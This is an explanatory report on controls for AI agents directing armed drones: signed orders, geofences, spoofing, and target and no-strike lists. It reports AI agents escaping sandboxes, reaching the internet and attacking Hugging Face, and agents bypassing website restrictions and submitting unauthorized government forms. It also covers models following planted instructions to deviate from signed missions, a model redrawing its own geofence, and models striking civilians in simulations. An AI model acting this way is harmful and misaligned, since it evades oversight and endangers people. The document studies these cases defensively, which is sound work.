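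All 570 runs of 19 security tests gave the required result. The checks slowed file-handling tests by about 12 to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36 to 62% on a physical one. The checks do not protect unlisted files or cover every channel between programs, and they fail if an attacker controls the kernel. The restriction is also conservative, because a program that has touched a no-egress file cannot regain network access during the task.

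No single position for a check seems best. A check near the model works with meaningful terms such as "designate target 7", but it misses what happens inside the tools. A check in the kernel covers every file and connection, but at that level a designation is only data that a program sends to a network address. A drone mission would need one check on the tool calls and another on the drone itself, just before the flight controls and the weapon.

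*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the execution boundary as the last point where a system can still deny an action. Its specification requires each permission at this boundary to cover one exact action with all its details filled in, and the agent can use each permission only once. If the action, the policy or the supporting evidence changes, the system has to decide again. In a test on financial transfers, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived together in each of 100 trials, and exactly one succeeded each time. On an armed drone, the same mechanism would stop one approval from releasing two munitions. It would not establish that the commander meant what the order stated, that the evidence was true, or that the weapon could not be released another way.

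A system with several checks can also drop a limit between one check and the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the agent's credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary to Bob.

They express the requirement as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives everything they would let through, α restates those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The formula therefore requires the controls to block everything the policy forbids. An armed drone's controls would violate it if the order allowed strikes on twelve targets but the credential the drone checked contained only "may release".

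### Signed orders

A signed order avoids that loss because it gives the gate the limits themselves. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a design for robots directed by a language model. Software turns the operator's request into a structured order, with separate fields for the robot, the permitted actions, the approved objects and regions, numerical limits such as speed, and the time when the order expires. The operator then checks and signs this structured order.

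A digital signature is a number that software computes from the exact text of the order and a private key that only the operator has. The gate checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the order. The model can read the order and write a different one, but it can't sign the new order without the private key.

For the drone mission, the order would name the drones and the permitted calls, and state the limits on targets, area, munitions and time. In the AuthGuard-R design, the gate then handles each proposed action as follows:

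1. It verifies the signature and confirms that the order has not expired.
2. It looks the order up in a register and refuses the action if someone has revoked the order or the robot has already completed it. This keeps anyone from reusing yesterday's order.
3. It compares the robot named in the order with the identity stored on the robot, so an order for one drone is useless on another.
4. It compares the action, object, region and numerical values with the order, along with any conditions on the robot's state.
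5. It confirms that any additional approvals are present, then updates the register and records the decision.

The design also labels each piece of data with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, a camera, a retrieved document or the model itself. For each field of the order, a rule lists the sources that may set it. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot with a signed order to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The model may report this and propose the new route. But the camera is not one of the sources that may set the destination, so the gate blocks the robot from going to Station 103 until the operator signs a new order.

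The label records where a value came from, not whether it is true, so the robot waits unnecessarily if the notice is genuine, as it may well be. In a hospital the delay is a few minutes, but a drone crew that has to obtain a new signature may lose the target. Staff will be tempted to avoid such delays by signing broader orders. An order for "any vehicle in the area" would rarely need an update, but it would restrict very little.

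A second gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both gates accept. To show why one gate is not enough, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven actions that were physically harmless but outside the signed order, such as carrying the wrong object. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, while the two gates together rejected them and accepted all seven permitted actions. The safety gate was certain to fail because the eleven actions were chosen to pass it, but the example shows that a robot can follow a collision-free route to the wrong place.

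The main experiment tested whether real models would propose unauthorized actions. In 240 live trials, the researchers gave a model a signed mission and exposed it to untrusted text with instructions to deviate from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed those instructions in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions.

The gate's perfect score mostly shows that its code works. The researchers counted a deviation only when the model's action changed a protected field of the order, and the gate compares those fields with the order, so a correct gate would reject every deviation. The live trials did not test the check for forbidden capabilities, because neither model tried to use one, even in the 40 trials meant to provoke this. The difference between the models is more useful, because replacing one with the other raised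 the rate of bad proposals from 19% to 72% and the gate needed no change.

An earlier run may be the most instructive part of the study. The order was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that if the code that compares actions with the order is correct, an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorized action accepted is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two different orders with the same digital fingerprint. Both chances are negligible if the cryptography is sound. But the proof assumes that the gate receives accurate information. If the robot's navigation system places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate can approve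 an action in the wrong room even though the signature is valid.

In the experiments, the gate judged descriptions of actions produced by the models, with no physical robot or simulator involved. The tests included only seven permitted actions, far too few to estimate how often the gate would block legitimate work. The design looks sound to build on, but nobody has yet shown how it performs on a moving vehicle whose situation changes every few seconds.

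### The July and October 2026 incidents

Withholding a tool is the strongest limit on an agent only if the agent really has no access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what a program can affect outside them. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another.

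Both barriers failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated, and estimates that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

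These agents had reduced safeguards and tasks that called for breaking into software, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a targeting agent would try something similar. It is much better evidence about boundaries, because OpenAI believed it had removed a capability when it had only closed the routes it knew about. A team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed.

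OpenAI says it is now creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It is also spending more computing power on monitoring the models' reasoning. METR did not examine these plans, so its report doesn't show whether they are sufficient.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October involved agents acting on real websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the models submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message offering information about a homicide. The agents seem to have been limited partly by the websites' own restrictions and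 partly by the models' restraint, because a live web connection allowed much more than the tasks required.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The company has also added a monitor, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes as a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find that models had taken advantage of sandboxes that staff had misconfigured.

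Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is also building network controls to restrict when agents can reach the internet, along with monitoring that should block malicious agents in real time.

A team can often test an agent without giving it access to the live web, but a military force can't disconnect an agent from the drones it is supposed to direct. The force therefore has to rely more on signing keys that the agent doesn't hold and on checks of each tool call, including whether the drone may fly where the agent is sending it.

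## How do geofences work, and when do they fail?

A gate checks where an agent is sending a drone by comparing the destination with a boundary stored as coordinates. Most geofences consist of a polygon on the map, minimum and maximum altitudes, and sometimes a start and end time. The comparison is easy to get right, but locating the drone is harder because its position usually comes from weak satellite signals that an enemy can jam or imitate.

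### The check

The hypothetical mission area is a rectangle, so the gate only has to confirm that a point lies between 0 and 10 km east and between 0 and 6 km north. Real boundaries follow rivers and borders. For these, the software draws a line from the point in one direction and counts how many sides of the boundary polygon it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This check takes a few lines of code, so it is small enough to test as thoroughly as Anderson wanted.

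The gate should test the destination before each move and the drone's actual position throughout the flight. Testing the destination stops a bad order before the drone moves, but wind or a failing motor can still carry the drone over the boundary. The gate should also test the path, because in an L-shaped area a straight line between two permitted points can cross forbidden ground.

An altitude limit is ambiguous unless it comes with a reference level. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, lets operators give the vertical extent of a flight as height above ground or altitude above sea level. Many autopilots instead measure height from the launch point. On a plateau 300 m above sea level, a drone sent to "120 m" will fly normally if that is height above ground, but if it is altitude above sea level, the destination is 180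 m underground.

The time window must also allow for the flight home. A drone 10 km from its launch point takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds to return at 20 m/s. If the area has to be empty at 16:00, the drone must turn back by 15:51:40, so a gate that only refuses new moves after 16:00 acts too late.

### Why the fence needs a margin

A moving drone cannot stop at the line. It keeps its speed until the system reacts, then covers more ground while braking, and it may already be closer to the boundary than its instruments indicate. For speed v, delay t, braking rate a and position error e, the margin is

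m = vt + v²/(2a) + e.

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s, braking at 5 m/s² and a position error of 5 m, needs a margin of 10 + 40 + 5 = 55 m. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it makes up most of the margin at high speeds.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.4 m | 5 m | 6.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m | 20 m |
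| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 5 m | 55 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 160 m | 5 m | 185 m |

Civil drone operators do a similar calculation. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation office, adds several position errors to the distance flown during the reaction time and the distance needed to stop. It calculates braking from how far the drone can tilt, and a deceleration of 5 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 27 degrees. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office (FOCA), lists the errors to allow for, which include navigation system errors, map errors and the drone's failure to hold its course exactly.

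The delay depends heavily on who or what does the braking. FOCA says planners typically allow a remote pilot five seconds to notice a conflict with another aircraft and begin to avoid it. If a pilot took that long to react at the fence, a drone at 20 m/s would cover 100 m before it started to brake, and the margin would be 145 m.

Planners can apply the margin by drawing a second polygon inside the first. A 55 m margin takes up about 3% of the 60-square-kilometer mission area. In a square 200 m across, the same margin would leave only a fifth of the area, so a drone in a tight space has to fly slowly enough to need a smaller margin.

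### The fence around the weapon

A geofence can keep a drone inside an area and still let its munitions land outside. Suppose a drone flies straight toward the boundary at 20 m/s, 100 m above the ground, and drops an unguided munition 60 m before reaching it. The drone is still inside even the inner polygon at that point, but the munition takes about 4.5 seconds to fall. Ignoring air resistance, it travels 90 m forward and lands 30 m outside the area.

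The gate on weapon release therefore has to predict the impact point and draw a circle around it, with a radius equal to the distance at which the explosion could injure someone. The whole circle must fit inside the boundary. If that radius is 150 m and the position error is 5 m, the drone has to release at least 245 m before the line. The calculation has no braking term because nobody can stop the munition after release. For a guided munition, the gate would check the coordinates loaded into it, and a cautious designer would also consider where it could land if the guidance failed.

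Civil regulators apply this reasoning to the aircraft. FOCA requires a "ground risk buffer" outside the flight area, sized to cover where a drone might come down after a failure. A one-way attack drone needs the calculations for both an aircraft and a munition because it is both.

### DroneServer

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, tested a geofence with language models issuing the commands. Their software, DroneServer, sits between a model and a drone's autopilot, the onboard program that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands. They treat the model as an untrusted commander, so the limits on where the drone may fly do not depend on the model obeying them.

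The server runs the same checks on every tool call, covering the caller's permissions, the altitude and speed limits, the fence and the state of the aircraft. If the checking code fails, the server blocks the command. The server keeps its own fence in addition to the autopilot's. A single setting can turn off the autopilot's fence, and ArduPilot and PX4, the two autopilots in the study, use different names for their fence settings. When a model submits a whole flight plan, the server checks it against the fence before uploading it.

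The main experiment used simulated aircraft and eleven models from four companies, counting Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning as two. One mission was to fly to a point 50 km due north, far beyond the fence. Each model received it five times on each autopilot, for 110 trials in total, and no aircraft left the permitted area. In 48 trials the model declined in words and never sent the command. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server's fence blocked it.

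As with AuthGuard-R, the models behaved differently from one another, but the outcome never changed. The 62 refusals were all of almost the same order, though, so they test the fence little more than one refusal would. A point 50 km away is also an easy case, and doesn't test whether the margin is wide enough for a drone flying fast along the edge.

In another mission, the models had to look up the nearest hospital on Google Maps and fly there, but the server blocked flights to any hospital outside the fence. In one run, GLM-4.7 Flash reached its hospital, then uploaded and activated a new fence around it. It could not fly home afterwards because every command to return was refused. The mistake stranded only a simulated drone, but it is a good reason not to give an agent on a strike mission tools for drawing or clearing fences.

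Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 adversarial cases imitating a hostile or confused commander. In some, the commander submits forged confirmation codes or flight plans that leave the area, and in one it tries to turn off the autopilot's fence. All 29 produced the specified result, including four requests that the server was supposed to allow. In separate trials with live models and planted instructions, the limits on altitude, speed and area held every time, although some models got past the confirmation step for dangerous commands.

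All these checks together took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call over 80,551 calls. A drone at 20 m/s moves 2.4 mm in that time. The models were far slower: on the real aircraft, the minimum time for a model to decide and act was about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and 4.6 seconds with PX4. At the same speed, the drone would travel 38 m and 92 m in those times. A 55 m margin assumes a half-second delay, so it would be too small if the drone had to wait for the model's command to brake.

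The same server then controlled real quadcopters in netted cages, with a human safety pilot ready to take over by radio. During one flight, the server received an order to send the drone to a point 30 m outside the fence. The server rejected it, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. This shows that the check works on a real aircraft in flight, at least in a cage with a speed limit of 2 m/s.

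Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They wrote the 29 cases themselves and ran them against a simulator, and six of the cases only confirm that bugs from an earlier review have stayed fixed. No outside team attacked the system. The fence is two-dimensional, with a separate limit on altitude, so it seems unable to express a rule such as "stay above 100 m over the village, but fly as low as you like elsewhere".

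The most revealing defects involved altitude. Five times during development, a confusion between reference points turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. In one case the reference point had moved, because an autopilot resets its zero altitude to its current height each time someone arms the motors. That shift caused four defects in the safety code. Each time, the code compared two numbers correctly, but one of them was measured from a different reference point than the programmers thought.

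A real ArduPilot drone also got wrong altitude data, even though nobody had attacked it. Nearby electronics had warmed its barometer, which measures altitude through air pressure. When the propellers started, their airflow cooled the barometer, and the reading rose as if the drone were climbing. The autopilot descended to correct for this, while every display showed a steady altitude. Neither the safety checks nor the model could detect the error.

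### Ship guns and consumer drones

Navies used a much older kind of fence. A warship's deck gun can turn far enough to point at the ship's own bridge, so engineers fitted cutouts that break the firing circuit while the barrel points into a blocked sector. The gun will not fire there even if the gunner pulls the trigger. The cutout is a gate in the full sense, and it is very dependable because it measures only the angle between the gun and the ship and uses no outside signal that an enemy could jam. However, it protects only the ship. It works the same way wherever the ship is, so it cannot keep shells out of a neutral port.

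The drone maker DJI has built satellite-based geofences into its consumer drones since 2013. Its software kept the drones out of restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced in January that these zones in the United States would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the operator but lets them decide whether to enter. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible and that drones now broadcast their identity, which makes violations easier to trace. In a statement quoted by Newsshooter, the company said the system had always been "educational", not a means of enforcement.

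The week before the change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and temporarily put it out of service, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025). The old system was still in force, so it had not prevented every dangerous flight. But DJI's reasons for the change depend on a human operator whom the authorities can identify and punish. They apply poorly to an AI agent, which receives a warning as just more text in its input, so replacing an enforced zone with a warning zone would leave it to the agent to obey the limit.

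### Jamming and spoofing

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can block them with noise, and the receiver stops producing a reliable position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate false positions.

Jamming is the easier problem for a gate because the gate can often detect that its data are missing. DroneServer blocks takeoffs and new moves when its flight data are missing or out of date, but it still allows the drone to hold its position, land or return.

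Spoofing can defeat a correctly written fence. Suppose the permitted area is 10 km wide from west to east, and a spoofer shifts every position reading 3 km to the west. The agent sends a drone to a point 9 km east of the western edge, and the gate allows the move because the destination is inside the area. The drone flies east until its receiver reads 9 km, but by then it is at 12 km, 2 km outside the boundary. Every position check along the way has passed, and a check on weapon release would pass too. Many systems also get the time from satellites, so a spoofer may be able to falsify the clock as well.

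A second fence does not help if it uses the same false position as the first. DroneServer's fence has its own code and settings, separate from the autopilot's fence, but the server takes the aircraft's position from the autopilot's estimate and never reads the sensors directly, so an error in that estimate affects both fences.

In September 2026, electronic warfare apparently sent an armed Russian drone into Lithuania, which neither side was attacking. NATO jets shot down the drone, a Gerbera, on the night of September 15, the first time anyone had destroyed a drone over the country. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that it carried an explosive device, which the Lithuanians made safe. President Gitanas Nausėda said preliminary information indicated that Russia had aimed it at Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare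 had thrown it off course. He called this the most likely explanation, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026).

Ukrainian drones have strayed as well. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in June that Russian electronic warfare might explain several flights over the Baltic states (*Маємо свої плани*, 2026). *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that in November at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and that the authorities told people to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a city of about 300,000.

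None of these reports mentions a geofence or an AI agent, so they are not evidence that a spoofer has defeated either. If Nausėda's account is right, the Lithuanian case shows how large the position error can be. The drone came down between Kaunas and Kaišiadorys, tens of kilometers inside Lithuania, and a margin that allows 5 m for position error would not cover an error that large.

Swiss civil rules assume that a satellite receiver or a geofence may fail. Where the risk on the ground is higher, for instance with a crowd of about 20,000 within a kilometer, FOCA, the civil aviation regulator, requires the chance of a drone leaving its permitted volume to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. No single failure, including that of the geofence, may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Operators usually meet these requirements with a tether or a separate device that forces the drone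 down, for example by cutting power to the motors. The device must not depend on the automatic flight controls.

An armed drone could carry such a device too, but the drone would come down with its explosives. Someone would also need a source other than the drone, such as radar, to know that it had left the area.

### What inertial and visual navigation add

Inertial navigation uses no outside signal, so an enemy transmitter cannot feed it a false one. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how the drone speeds up and turns, and software adds up these movements from a known starting point to estimate its position. But small errors add up too. In the simplest case, a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position is off by 18 m after one minute and by 1,800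 m after ten. The error would exceed the 5 m allowance in the margin after about half a minute. Better sensors drift more slowly, but they cost more and often weigh more.

Inertial sensors can also check the satellite position. If the receiver reports a jump of 3 km in one second while the accelerometers register steady flight, the gate can reject the new position. A false position that shifts slowly is harder to detect. At 1 m per second, it would be off by 600 m after ten minutes, well within the possible error of the inertial system in the example.

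A drone can correct the drift by matching camera images of the ground with stored ones, which gives its position without a radio signal. This works poorly in fog, in darkness and over water, and shelling can change the landscape so much that the images no longer match. Optical flow, a simpler method, measures how the ground moves across the camera's view. It needs no stored images, but its errors also accumulate. Ramos Silva and Burke flew one drone without GPS in an indoor cage about 3 m across, using optical flow and a laser rangefinder with the same server and tools. They did not test longer flights, where drift would matter.

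A fence can account for this uncertainty if its margin grows with the position error. With an error of 1,800 m and the other figures unchanged, the margin in the mission area would be 1,850 m, and the inner polygon would shrink to about a quarter of the original area. If the uncertainty kept growing, the permitted area would eventually disappear, and the gate would block every weapon release.

If a geofence refuses to let a drone act when its position is uncertain, an enemy could stop strikes by jamming, without shooting down any drones. Commanders will dislike that, and some will want to widen the limits when jamming starts. The case for refusing is still strong for weapon releases, because nobody can say where the munition would land. It is much weaker for the flight home, because moving may still be safer than staying put, even with a poor position estimate.

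## How do target lists and no-strike lists work, and what do they miss?

A munition can land inside its permitted area and still hit the wrong building. To prevent this, a force can give the gate a target list of what the drone may attack and a no-strike list of what it may not. An entry may name a single object at known coordinates, such as a warehouse, or a protected place, such as a hospital. It may also describe a class of objects that a sensor recognizes by a signature, a measurable feature such as the pulses a radar sends out. Software can easily compare a proposed strike with these entries, but it is much harder to establish that the object in front of the drone is the one on the list and that the entry is still correct.

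### Named objects, classes and protected places

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO staffs narrow a pool of candidate targets in stages, applying operational and legal criteria, until some are approved for attack. People have therefore chosen a named target before the drone takes off. This works well for bridges and warehouses but poorly for trucks, which may leave before the drone arrives.

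When people specify a class of target rather than an individual one, the weapon finds the individual target itself. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Its operators know what kind of object it will attack but not which one. Such weapons compare what their sensors detect with a target profile that people defined beforehand. Sari expects them to do little more than that for the foreseeable future, because a weapon in flight has far less information and computing power than a headquarters.

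So far, armed forces have mostly used weapons of this kind where few civilians are around. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service on warships since 1980, shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft without operator input. On land, an air-defense radar sends out the same pulses beside a school as in an empty field, so its signature doesn't show what is around it.

A missing entry has opposite effects in the two lists. A target list is an allowlist, so the gate refuses a strike on any building that isn't listed. A no-strike list blocks only strikes on what it contains, so it does not protect a clinic that opened last month and hasn't been added. The hypothetical drone mission has twelve named targets, so the no-strike list is a backup. If the commander had approved "any air-defense radar" instead, only the no-strike list would protect particular places, and neither list would protect a place missing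 from it.

### How US forces compile their lists

*Joint Targeting* (2013), a public manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the American system. Staffs compile a no-strike list of objects protected by international law or the rules of engagement. They do this in parallel with the list of candidate targets and independently of it. An earlier Joint Chiefs instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), names the kinds of places that belong on the no-strike list, including hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies.

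A restricted-target list contains lawful targets that the force may attack only under certain conditions. The manual's examples include a ban on striking by day and a requirement to use a particular weapon. Exceeding a restriction requires approval from the headquarters that imposed it. A gate can easily check conditions like these.

An object can also move between lists. In the manual's example, a church that is used to store weapons may lose its protection, and the staff may then take it off the no-strike list. The gate can enforce that decision, but making it requires judgment that nobody can write as a rule.

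A no-strike list protects a site only if the aim point is checked against it. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that November that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the usual briefing. Shortly before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to its headquarters. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there realized that the coordinates matched the hospital's. Software that had to check the coordinates against the list before the gun could fire would have found the match at once.

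### What the gate compares

Suppose target 9 is a warehouse 6,200 m east and 3,400 m north of the southwestern corner of the mission area, and the agent asks to designate sensor track 31 as target 9. A gate that only checks whether target 9 is on the list will allow the call, even if track 31 is something else. The gate must therefore ignore the agent's label, get the track's position from the tracking system and match that position against the list itself. Source labels like those in AuthGuard-R would let the gate reject any identity that came from the model.

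The match needs a tolerance because no measured position is exact. If the sensor can be off by 20 m and the listed coordinates by 10 m, the warehouse may appear up to 30 m from its listed position. With a smaller tolerance, the gate would sometimes reject the right building. If a clinic on the no-strike list is 40 m east and 30 m north of the warehouse, the two are √(40² + 30²) = 50 m apart. Whether the gate accepts or rejects a track then depends on where the track appears.

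| Position of the track (east, north) | Distance from the warehouse | Distance from the clinic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,184 m, 3,388 m | 20 m | 70 m | Matches target 9 |
| 6,216 m, 3,412 m | 20 m | 30 m | Matches both, so the gate refuses |
| 6,240 m, 3,430 m | 50 m | 0 m | Matches the clinic, so the gate refuses |
| 6,200 m, 3,450 m | 50 m | 45 m | Matches neither, so the gate refuses |

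The second track is nearer to the warehouse, but it could be either building. If the combined error is r, position alone reliably separates two entries only when they are more than 2r apart. Here r is 30 m, so the buildings would have to be more than 60 m apart, and they are only 50 m apart. A gate that chose the nearest entry would sometimes approve a strike on the clinic. To tell the buildings apart, the force needs a more accurate sensor or another distinguishing feature, such as the shape of the roof.

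The gate also has to account for the area the explosion would affect. With the 150 m injury radius from the geofence example, a munition that hit the warehouse would endanger people at the clinic. A gate that required this distance from every no-strike entry would refuse the strike even if the match were perfect. This check works without the drone recognizing anything, but only if the clinic's listed location is correct.

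Listed coordinates are of little use for a vehicle, which can move, so the gate needs a sensor that can recognize the target. A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a camera mistakes a bus for a launcher 2% of the time and a thermal sensor does so 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong in 0.1% of cases. If the same conditions cause both errors, the figure could be as high as 2%, and the second sensor would add nothing. Two language models examining the same photograph are a poor substitute for two sensors, because a misleading photograph can cause both to make the same mistake.

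A gate should also take facts such as whether an aircraft is climbing or descending directly from the instrument, not from a person's or an agent's account. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, but the ship's recorded data later showed that it had been climbing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recalls that investigators blamed the disaster on overwhelmed personnel.

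### Stuxnet

The most closely studied example of target conditions inside a weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed this. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, of the security company Symantec, analyzed its code in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

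One of its two attack sequences applied these conditions before it interfered with any machinery:

1. The infected computer had to run Siemens software for programming industrial controllers.
2. The controller had to be a particular Siemens model, with a particular type of communications module.
3. The controller's configuration had to include at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish.
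4. The converters had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that suits centrifuges and very little else.

Stuxnet read these facts from the equipment, so it didn't depend on anyone's belief about whose computer it had reached. It was also set to stop infecting computers after June 24, 2012, although it relied on each computer's clock for the date.

These conditions restricted Stuxnet's sabotage but did not stop it from spreading. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet erased itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers, but each newly infected computer could infect new drives. If each computer infected just one drive, and each drive infected three more computers, the tenth round alone would add 3¹⁰ = 59,049 computers. Stuxnet also spread through local networks, where the three-computer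 limit did not apply.

Symantec's analysis suggests that the conditions on the sabotage were strict enough that most of those computers suffered no physical consequences, but their owners still had to find and remove the worm. Limits on an agent that works on military networks also need to distinguish between attacking a computer and entering it. A target list that applies only to the final attack lets the agent enter every computer along the way, unless another gate limits which computers it may connect to.

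### Leaving the choice to the model

A force could avoid compiling lists by describing the enemy in general terms and letting a language model pick the targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 behave when they have that choice, without adapting them for military use. The models played countries in conflict in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, and chose actions over many turns.

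All three models attacked civilian objects, in breach of the principle of distinction, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall also scored each strike by its expected civilian casualties. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

All three models are long out of date, and Drinkall doesn't offer the figures as a prediction of how a system built for the military would behave. A model that plays a whole country also has far more freedom than an agent with five tools and an order. The increase over time still seems worth taking seriously, because a short test before a mission would miss that kind of change. A target list doesn't change between the first turn and the last. If the twelve entries were lawful and identification was sound, a gate would have refused every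 civilian strike, however many the model proposed.

Lists are less help with dual-use objects, which Drinkall counts separately. A power station may supply both an air-defense headquarters and a hospital. Whether a force may attack it depends on what the army is using it for at the time and what the city would lose, so knowing the type of object isn't enough to decide. Someone has to assess each object individually, and the decision goes out of date when the object's use changes.

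### The strike on the school at Minab

A target-list entry that looks lawful can also be wrong because it is out of date. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175 dead and attributes the strike to a US "targeting error". According to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

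By mid-March, press reports were blaming outdated targeting data. Later accounts said people had known the data were old. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), a Bosnian report from July, says senior commanders knowingly bypassed warnings in key databases and approved the strikes. A Greek account in *CNN* (Σγούρδου, 2026) attributes a similar finding to the American broadcaster.

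In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the strike on an Iranian school, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of the investigation in a partisan newsletter, names only AI in its headline.

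The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed an intelligence review, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that they were still unreleased.

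AI's role in the strike on the school is also unsettled. The military's Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. Palantir, Maven's developer, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

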